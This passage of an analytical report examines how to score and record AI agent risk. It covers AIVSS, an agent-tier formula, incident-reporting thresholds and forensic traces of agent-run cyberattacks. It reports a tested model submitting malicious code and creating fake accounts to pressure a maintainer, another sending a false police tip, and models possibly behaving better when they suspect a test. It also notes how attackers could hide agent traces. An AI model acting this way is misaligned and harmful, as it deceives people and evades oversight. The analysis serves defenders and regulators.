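One of OWASP's own examples is a milder case of the same problem. An attacker gradually persuades an online assistant to give inaccurate answers. The flaw's CVSS score is 2.1 and the assistant gets 0 for tools, but the flaw's AIVSS score is 7.1, or High. The points come mostly from factors such as memory, unpredictability and the use of ordinary language. A misleading assistant can do real harm, but how much depends on who relies on it and for what, and none of the ten factors covers this.

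OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores run only from 7.1 to 10, with seven rated Critical and three High. A team deciding what to fix first would learn less from the AIVSS severity bands than from the CVSS ones, because CVSS divides the same ten flaws among all four bands.

The order barely changes either, although OWASP says the agent factors can significantly reshuffle a ranking. Among the ten examples, only one pair out of 45 switches order. A 7.1 flaw whose effects cascade between agents overtakes a 7.4 flaw that involves impersonation. But all ten have fairly high factor sums, from 6.5 to 9.5. AIVSS should be more useful for comparing the same flaw in very different agents, as in the first and last rows of the table.

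The breakdown of the score may be more useful than the total. When most of the points come from the agent, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by removing tools or adding human oversight, rather than focusing on the flaw. For the insurer, that would mean stopping the agent from emailing strangers, which would also protect against undiscovered flaws.

### The average in version 0.5

Version 0.5, from 2025, combined the two parts differently. It added up the ten agent factors (a slightly different set), averaged the total with the CVSS score and multiplied the result by *E*:

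AIVSS = [(*C* + *F*) / 2] × *E*

In OWASP's main example, an attacker gives an agent malicious instructions that make it misuse its tools and infect a company's systems. The flaw scored 9.4 on CVSS, which is Critical, and the agent scored 8.5 out of 10. The combined score was (9.4 + 8.5) / 2 × 0.97, or 8.7, which lowered the flaw's rating to High even though the agent was powerful.

The score fell further for less powerful agents. With an agent score of 2, the same flaw would have received 5.5, or Medium. Even the maximum agent score of 10 would only have brought the result back to 9.4. Averaging could therefore hide how severe a flaw was, but at the default *E* it could not raise the score of one this severe.

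A team that scored only flaws in agents might still have ranked them sensibly, because the average lowered most of the severe ones. But OWASP kept the 0-to-10 scale for compatibility, and most companies have ordinary software too. A team using both scores would have fixed an ordinary flaw that CVSS rated 9.0 before the 9.4 flaw in the agent. Adding information about the agent would have caused this ranking error.

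Version 0.8 fixes this. Before the adjustment for protections, its formula amounts to a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10, so the agent's factors can raise the score but never lower it. OWASP now gives nearly the same attack a score of 9.9.

### A score for the agent itself

AIVSS still needs a flaw to start from. The insurer's agent that closed 4,000 genuine claims had no flaw of the kind CVSS rates, and nobody attacked it. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score that a bank can give an agent before anything goes wrong:

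*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

- *I*, from 1 to 10, is the most harm a wrong or manipulated output could do. The business manager responsible for the agent sets it, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns.
- *A*, from 1 to 5, is autonomy. At 1 a person approves every action, and at 5 nobody reviews individual actions.
- *T*, from 0 to 20, is a weighted count of tools. A tool that reads internal data counts 0.5, one that reads outside data 1, one that makes reversible changes 2.5 and one that makes irreversible changes 5. Anything above 20 counts as 20.

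The highest possible *R* is 38. Agents with an *R* of 28.5 or more are in Tier 1 and face the strictest tests, those with at least 15.2 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. The table shows scores for three of the imaginary bank's agents, based on assumed impact values.

| Agent | *I* | *A* | *T* | *R* | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent with fifty read-only tools | 1 | 5 | 20 | 11.0 | 3 |
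| Payments agent that acts alone | 8 | 5 | 5 | 26.0 | 2 |
| Payments agent that needs approval for every payment | 8 | 1 | 5 | 6.8 | 3 |

Multiplying impact by autonomy improves on AIVSS because autonomy then adds more to the score when impact is higher. Moving an agent from the lowest autonomy to the highest adds 2.4 points if its impact is 1 and 24 points if its impact is 10.

The supervised payments agent, which can move money, scores lower than the research agent, which can't. That might be reasonable if the reviewer reads every payment request. But the formula gives the same score if the reviewer approves them all unread, and in that case the bank is examining the wrong agent first.

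The order of those two agents also depends on the weight of 0.6. If the bank raised it above about 0.83 and lowered the tools' weight to match, the supervised payments agent would rank higher. Narayanan and Nagaraj give no data to support 0.6. They describe the cap of 20 on tools as a choice made for their simulation, which a real bank would have to calibrate against its own records.

They do give a good reason for some cap. Without one, an agent that only reads documents could reach the top tier by having enough tools. But the tool weights count forty internal dashboards the same as four tools that execute trades, since both come to 20, and the cap means a fifth trading tool adds nothing to the score.

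Narayanan and Nagaraj show that tools add at most 8 points, so tools alone can't lift an agent out of Tier 3 if it has almost no points from impact and autonomy. They also say they prove that the breadth of an agent's tools alone can never raise its tier, but tools can still lift an agent that is near a boundary. The payments agent that acts alone has 26 points, and giving it thirteen read-only internal tools would raise it to 28.6, which is Tier 1, without changing its power to make payments.

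The formula may also count human oversight twice. The example for an impact of 10 is an agent that can trade or decide on credit without a person's confirmation, and the example for 5 is an agent that makes recommendations to a person. Adding a human check could therefore lower both *I* and *A*, which the formula multiplies.

The simulation tested a different part of the framework. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents, some of which depended on others, and made a trading agent fail its safety test. The framework blocked the six agents that relied directly or indirectly on the trading agent and left the other ten running. This is a sensible way to stop errors from spreading between agents. The simulation can't show whether agents with a higher *R* do more harm, because simulated agents cause no real harm. To choose weights with any confidence, a bank would need records of what real agents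 did wrong and what it cost.

### What counts as an incident

Several schemes already say which AI incidents people should record or report, but they disagree about events that do little or no harm.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. It builds on definitions that separate an *AI incident*, which has led to harm, from an *AI hazard*, which could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss can therefore count as a hazard.

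The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed a severity scale for it that runs from negligible to critical. The higher grades also cover harm that almost happened, so an event in which a few people nearly died can be graded "severe", the same as one in which they did die. The grade alone therefore doesn't show whether anybody got hurt.

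The EU's AI Act sets a legal threshold for a "serious incident". An AI system must directly or indirectly lead to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition leaves out near misses, and it covers a loss of control only if one of those outcomes follows.

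California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four categories of incident require harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth doesn't require harm and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

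| Scheme | Near misses | Loss of control without harm |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Yes, as hazards | Yes, if harm could plausibly follow |
| CSET's severity scale | Yes, at the grade of the harm that nearly happened | Only if harm nearly happened |
| EU AI Act | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Only some cases of deceiving the developer | Only some cases of deceiving the developer |

Lawmakers have a reason to set a higher threshold for reporting incidents than a database needs for recording them. A company that misses a legal deadline can face penalties, and a regulator who received a report every time an agent did something unexpected would have trouble finding the serious ones. But an event below the threshold can still be worth studying, and if the law doesn't require a report, the developer decides whether anyone outside hears about it.

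### A malicious submission and a false tip

Two events from July 2026 show how far these schemes can diverge from people's judgement of how serious something is.

In the first case, AISI was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI described the case in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and said no harm resulted. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

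In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed it in October as one of several unintended actions on real websites during its evaluations and internal use. The company called their impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

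Neither event seems to meet the EU's threshold, regardless of where it happened, because neither led to any of the listed harms. They also don't appear to fit SB 53, because nobody died or was injured, and the models deceived a software maintainer and the police, while the law's fourth category concerns deception of the developer. On CSET's scale, both would probably be negligible or minor, unless an analyst decided that something worse had nearly happened. The OECD's definitions fit best, and both events would be hazards under them.

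CVSS and AIVSS have nothing to score in either case, because the models didn't need a software flaw to send a tip or submit code. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, it would have become a flaw in the project that CVSS could rate.

A score for the agent might have helped beforehand, but only if somebody had foreseen the danger. To set *I* correctly for Haiku 4.5 in an internal test, an assessor would have had to imagine the model contacting a murder inquiry. Assessors who assumed the test could have no outside effects would have set the impact too low.

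The October guidance on rogue agents from NIST and two other American agencies doesn't appear to settle how to grade such events, and 三村's report on it mentions no severity scale. In an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises NIST's approach for leaving victims exposed. The false tip gives that general worry some support. Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", which suggests that those affected may want to hear about an event even when it did them little harm.

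### Whether potential harm should count

The best reason to score potential harm is that realised harm can depend on luck. Suppose one malicious submission in 1,000 gets into a popular piece of software and causes losses of $50 million, and the rest do nothing. The expected harm of each submission is $50,000, but a database of 500 such submissions would have about a 61% chance of containing none that caused harm. An analyst who looked only at outcomes would then conclude that the behaviour was safe.

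Any measure of danger from agents should capture expected harm rather than the harm that happened to follow on one occasion. Near misses are therefore valuable data. If only the rare disasters are recorded, nobody can work out how often the same behaviour ends harmlessly, or learn from it before the first disaster.

The figure of one in 1,000 is invented. An analyst who thought the chance was one in 100 would put the expected harm at $500,000, and one who thought it was one in 100,000 would put it at $500. Both could defend their estimates, because nobody has the data to correct them. The false tip is even harder to judge. It could conceivably lead to a wrongful arrest, but the police also receive false tips from people and have ways of checking them. An analyst who assumes that every later safeguard fails can rate almost any mistake as a catastrophe.

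The CVSS Base score describes a reasonable worst case. In version 4, FIRST changed how information about real attacks affects the score, partly because of concerns that many Base scores were too high. A company with hundreds of Critical flaws can't treat them all as urgent. Incident scores based on the worst imaginable outcome would probably also be too high to help companies decide what is urgent. Companies that report on their own agents would also have an incentive to imagine mild outcomes, while companies that sell protection would have an incentive to imagine severe ones.

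These objections are stronger against combining potential and realised harm in a single grade than against estimating potential harm. An incident record could give realised harm and estimated potential harm separately, with the reasoning behind the estimate. Readers who distrusted the estimate could ignore it and still know what happened.

With AI agents, investigators can also avoid some of the guesswork by running the same situation again, as AISI did with Mythos 5. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This is evidence about how likely the behaviour is to recur, and it makes the event look more serious than its outcome did.

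A replay can't show how much damage a successful attack would do, since that depends on who uses the software and how soon someone notices it. Replays may also become less reliable as models improve. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they more often said they were being tested, so some of the improvement may reflect how they behave when they suspect a test.

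## Recording techniques and agent properties together

AISI could replay Mythos 5's attack because it had the model and had built the test. Investigators of a real break-in seldom have either, so anyone who studies the attack later depends on records made at the time. These records usually include a list of techniques. MITRE could add an entry for orchestration, or categories that apply across techniques. Analysts could also record how the steps connect, or attach a separate description of the agent.

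### One more entry, or a label on every step

A new entry would close the coverage gap, because an analyst could cite it and search for every campaign recorded under it. But as with GTG-1002, it would raise a campaign's technique count by only one. Operation B, the hypothetical agent-run attack on thirty companies, would go from ten techniques to eleven, while the human-run operation A would stay at ten.

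The entry would become less useful to analysts as more attackers used agents. An analyst could use it to pick out an unusual group if 5% of recorded operations had it, but would learn almost nothing from it if 95% did. Guru and colleagues expect ordinary AI-assisted techniques to become too common to be informative, and think the scaffolding around the model will then set the riskiest attackers apart. But anyone can now download much of that scaffolding, so orchestration could become just as common.

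Their own proposal goes beyond a single entry to "new cross-cutting categories" for agentic, autonomous and decision-making behaviour, and they are discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK might change. One way would be to let analysts attach a label to any technique. An analyst could mark all ten steps in operation B as chosen by an AI model, and none in operation A. A measure that used the labels could rank B well above A, though the labels wouldn't show how many companies B attacked.

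The labels would need careful definitions. Guru and colleagues list several behaviours that ATT&CK lacks, including AI-directed execution with no human intervention and the autonomous selection of targets. Neither strictly fits GTG-1002, because people chose its targets and approved its main steps. But Claude worked without intervention for up to four hours at a time, so an analyst would need to know how long an AI must work alone before the first label applies.

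### Attack Flow and the agent profile

Analysts can already record the sequence of an attack with Attack Flow, a tool from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. They use it to turn the evidence from an incident into a diagram of connected actions, much like an attack graph drawn after the event. For the accounts clerk's firm, the diagram would have one arrow from the false invoice to the clerk's password and another from the password to the login.

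An analyst needs good logs to draw the diagram's arrows. If an intruder had two ways of getting the same password, the victim may never find out which one the intruder used. Like an attack graph, the diagram also doesn't show who made the decisions, so A's diagram could match B's at every company.

An agent profile would record what the diagram leaves out: how many organisations the agent attacked, how fast it worked, how many steps it took between approvals, what it could access and what it could decide alone. It's the most informative of the four additions and the hardest to fill in.

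| Addition | What it records | Who could fill it in | Which failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration entry | Whether an AI model ran the sequence | Anyone with evidence that it did | Coverage gap |
| Cross-cutting categories | Which steps the model chose or carried out alone | Mainly the model's provider | Coverage gap; some ranking failures, if the measure uses the labels |
| Attack Flow | How one step led to the next | An investigator with the victim's logs | Ranking failures that come from order |
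| Agent profile | Pace, targets, approvals, access and authority | Several parties, each with part of it | Ranking failures that come from pace, scale and control |

These additions would not correct an undercount by themselves, because someone would also have to compare the measure with actual or estimated losses. Some researchers have tried to build measures that use catalogue steps to estimate losses in dollars.

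### SaferAI's nine models

Murray and colleagues, in work led by the research organisation SaferAI, applied their four-factor model (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They split the chance of success into the ATT&CK tactics that the attack can't do without. Each estimate assumes that the attacker has succeeded at the tactic before, so the steps don't have to be independent:

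P(success) = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × P(*sₙ* | *sₙ*₋₁)

Here *s*₁ means that the attacker succeeds at the first tactic, and so on. One probability covers every use of a tactic in the attack. If an intruder moves between machines five times and retries twice, the expert has to account for all of that in a single figure.

Their model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies by gangs of about ten people shows where an agent's speed would enter the calculation. Murray and colleagues assumed that half of a gang's attempts fail after one person-day of work, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take ten and may succeed. That averages 4.25 person-days, which they rounded up to five. At that rate, six gang members working on attacks could make six attempts a week. This seemed too many for a small gang to manage, so they halved it, giving about 150 a year. Records of past attacks suggested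 350. They settled on 200, with a plausible range from 75 to 500.

Suppose agents do four-fifths of the work, so that each attempt takes one person-day instead of five. The same calculation gives 15 attempts a week, or 780 a year. The gang's techniques haven't changed, but the expected harm is about five times as high if the chance of success and the damage per successful attempt stay the same. So a catalogue can be part of a measure that reflects speed and scale if someone assigns numbers to its steps and multiplies by the number of attempts. That measure is no longer action-level in the sense of premise 1.

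To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test tasks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). They asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached answered for the smaller-company ransomware model. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

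AI raised the estimated risk most for amateur phishing and lowered it for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 might hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which pulled down the averages, so at least part of the decrease is an artefact of the method.

The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of the nine models. The simulated experts expected police attention and a lack of infrastructure to limit it. Events since then make that look too cautious. In CrowdStrike's account of VAPOR PANDA, one operator directed attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days, about as many as the model's ten-person ransomware gang attempts in a year without AI. VAPOR PANDA's attacks were espionage, and the two sources may count attempts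 differently, but the gap is very large.

All the results depend heavily on judgement. The baseline of ten gangs comes from a chain of assumptions that starts with 700 ransomware affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with software rented from others. These are narrowed to 200 gangs of the right type, then to 80 that attack smaller companies, 32 that both lock and steal files, and about ten that get in through software flaws. The plausible range is one to 40 gangs. Combined with the range for attempts per gang, this gives between 75 and 20,000 attempts a year.

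The human experts also expected AI to add far more risk than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as much. One human expert's AI-assisted estimate was only a third of the baseline, perhaps because the expert overlooked the baseline.

In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's introduction to the method, a critic argued that asking experts for the total damage directly would be more accurate. The critic said the model leaves out large effects, such as criminals rushing into a profitable kind of attack and defenders spending more once they lose money. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts reason better about narrow questions and that breaking the estimate down shows where the risk comes from. They conceded that the fixed number of attempts is a serious weakness, and they hadn't tested the two approaches against each other.

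The critic may well be right about forecasting total losses. But the breakdown is useful for comparing agents with people, because a single total wouldn't show whether agents succeed more often or simply try more often. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, adds that numbers are easier to prove wrong. Events can contradict a forecast of more than $1 billion in yearly damage much more easily than a forecast of "significant" damage.

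Others also favour building on catalogues. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance for AI developers, recommends using frameworks such as ATT&CK to set out the steps of an attack, and stating the assumptions behind the threat model. Yuan and Murphy's *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explores Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, as a way to decide how much risk is too much. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks.

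### What each stage costs

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated the cost of each phase of an attack rather than its probability. They expect AI to do most harm by making phases easy that used to need rare skills or months of work. To find the expensive phases, they picked thirteen notable attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, and split them into the seven phases of the Cyber Kill Chain. Ten of Google's security experts then estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues priced the work at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total cost.

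Weaponisation (preparing the malicious code or other material for the attack) accounted for about 36% of the cost on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks. Reconnaissance accounted for 19%, and installation, in which the attacker secures a foothold, for only 3%.

If AI made weaponisation free and changed nothing else, an average attack would cost 64% as much, and an attacker could launch about 1.6 times as many for the same money. Making only installation free would allow just 3% more attacks. A plain count of techniques gives those from both phases the same weight.

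But those shares describe an attack on a single victim. Suppose an attacker spends $36,000 on tools and $64,000 on everything else at the first company. If he attacks thirty companies with the same tools, he pays the $36,000 once and the $64,000 thirty times, so the tools make up less than 2% of his costs. Reducing the cost of the work inside each network therefore matters far more to someone planning operation B than reducing the cost of malware.

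The cost figures also come from few experts. Two experts estimated the costs for seven of the attacks, while only one did so for each of the other six, with a second commenting. The last phase, in which attackers steal data or do damage, cost an average of $525,000 across the attacks where it was a bottleneck, but $16,500 when SolarWinds is excluded.

Rodriguez and colleagues also looked at more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks, and tested a Gemini model on 50 hacking challenges, of which it solved 11. They concluded that tests concentrated too much on exploiting software flaws and too little on reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping a foothold, where AI also showed promise. Models have improved so much since early 2025, when this work was done, that the score is out of date. The costs of human work should stay useful for longer, and could be a starting point for measuring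 what agents save.

### What victims can tell from the traces

All of this assumes that somebody can find out how an agent worked. Defenders see commands arriving on their machines but can't see who decided to send them. If they had to rate the attacker's autonomy, the agent profile could fill up with guesses that later analysts would mistake for data.

Agents do leave traces, though. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes some that were found by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the team's findings from more than ten campaigns between July and September. In each, the attackers planted a program on a web server that let them run commands there, then handed the work to an agent. People still set the goals and made the strategic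 decisions.

The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds once the agent took over. In every campaign the agent organised its commands under titled headers and wrote unusually detailed comments. In more than half of the campaigns, it left notes in its scripts explaining what it was doing and why.

Analysts would need the time of each command to judge an agent's pace, because the average over a campaign can make an agent look like a person. The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals* treats 800 different commands in 140 minutes as one every 1.4 seconds, but the average is one every 10.5 seconds, or somewhat less if any commands were repeated. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the agent worked in bursts with pauses between them. Another campaign involved more than 8,000 commands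 over 12 days, or roughly one every two minutes, which is slower than the human median.

The headers and notes suggest that a language model wrote the commands, but a person copying commands from a chatbot could leave the same headers. The speed suggests that software sent the commands, but a script without any AI can be even faster.

An agent's response to errors is better evidence. In one campaign, after an agent's attempts to gain more privileges failed, it tried five different techniques in turn. If a new and suitable command follows an unexpected error within two seconds, a person almost certainly didn't write it, and a fixed script is unlikely to have contained it. The analyst can then be fairly confident that a model chose that step, but she still can't tell who told it to go after the payment system.

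Approvals are the hardest part to see, because a five-minute gap in the victim's log might mean that an operator was reviewing the agent's findings, that the model was slow, or that the agent was attacking another company.

How strongly a trace indicates an agent also depends on how common the trace is in attacks without agents. Suppose agents run 30% of intrusions, and the headers appear in 90% of those and in 10% of the rest. An intrusion with headers then has a 79% chance of being agent-run. If attackers tell their agents to omit the headers, and only 20% of agent-run intrusions still have them, the chance falls to 46%. These figures are invented, and real ones can't be estimated from the campaigns Unit 42 describes. Finding headers in every campaign doesn't show that nearly all agents leave them, because agents that left none would have been harder to find.

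An attacker could easily drop the headers. Faking a human pace would slow the attack considerably, because 800 commands take about 19 minutes at 1.4 seconds each and more than five hours at 23.9 seconds. A defender who responds in four hours would catch the slower attack. Pace should therefore remain a useful sign of an agent when the attacker is racing a defender, but an attacker whose victims rarely check their alerts could slow down and still attack thirty of them at once.

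The number of targets can also be uncertain. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) describes another investigation, which covered 25 operations that people ran with AI assistance against at least 19 organisations. The investigators couldn't link every operation to a particular target.

### What the model's provider can see

A company that supplies the attacker's model can see much more of how he works, including his instructions, the model's replies and the tool calls. It can often see several victims from one account. Guru and colleagues are developing signals for behaviour that ATT&CK doesn't cover well, including long autonomous runs, an AI model's decisions to change direction, and attacks that use tools connected through MCP.

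The provider also can't see everything. An attacker's framework can send the model an automatic "continue" that looks like a person's approval, or get approval from its operator without involving the model. The provider may also never learn what happened to the victims. If the attacker runs an open model on their own machines, its developer can't see any of the activity.

Attackers also combine models. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes an attacker who used DeepSeek and Claude Code, with signs of two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code. No single provider could have seen the whole operation. The attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, both autonomously and manually, and Unit 42 could confirm success against only three.

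Investigators who recover the attacker's servers, as Gambit Security did after the Mexican breaches, can sometimes record both the techniques and the agent's properties. Those servers are probably the best source for an agent profile, but few investigations recover them.

Because the evidence varies so much, the profile should keep observations separate from conclusions. If the analyst was wrong about the agent's autonomy, "median gap of 1.4 seconds, from server logs" will still be useful, but "highly autonomous" on its own won't be. Analysts also need to be able to write "unknown" instead of choosing the nearest level on a scale.

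### The record for operations A and B

If one person runs operation B, picks the thirty companies and then leaves the agent to work without approvals, a joint record of the two operations might look like this.

| Field | Operation A | Operation B | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Ten | The same ten | Victims, mostly |
| Links between steps | Each step uses the result of an earlier one | The same at each company | Victims, in part |
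| Time to finish at one company | 30 hours | 30 minutes | Victims, from their first sight of the attacker |
| Companies attacked | One | Thirty | The provider, or victims who pool their records |
| Who chooses the steps | A human team | An AI model | The provider; victims can sometimes infer it |
| Steps between approvals | Not applicable | All ten | The provider, in part; the attacker's servers |
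| Access inside the network | The file server | The file server at each company | Victims |

Suppose losing the records costs each company $1 million. If nobody interrupts the attacks, A does $1 million of harm and B does $30 million, although they score the same on a list of techniques. If the defenders take four hours on average to respond, and catch the attacker at a random time as in the earlier calculation, A's expected harm falls to less than $600, while B's is still about $26 million.

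These calculations use only the time and the number of companies, so the result is the same whether a person or a model chose the steps. This answers much of the objection that defenders can't see autonomy, because they can measure time themselves and can often count targets by sharing records. Autonomy matters more for predicting future attacks. An operator who spent a few minutes on each company could probably attack three hundred next month, while a team that spent thirty hours on one could not.

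A company that lost its records would make many of the same decisions after either attack. It would write the same detection rules for password theft, change the same exposed passwords and tell the same customers. It would mainly use the rest of the incident record to learn how fast it has to respond. Staff who respond within four hours can usually stop A, but the company would need to block B in advance or contain it automatically.

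The record would make more difference to people who deal with many companies. After B, a national cybersecurity agency would have a reason to warn others at once, an insurer would have to consider thirty claims from one cause, and a response firm would need to plan for thirty clients calling on the same day. The model's provider could ban the operator's account, which might stop B until the operator switched to another model but would not affect A.

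A company whose own agent causes the damage can fill in the profile much more easily. The insurer whose agent closed 4,000 genuine claims could look up which records the agent could change, whether anyone had to approve a closure and how many claims it closed in an hour. The insurer would use those facts to decide what the agent may do once it is back in use.
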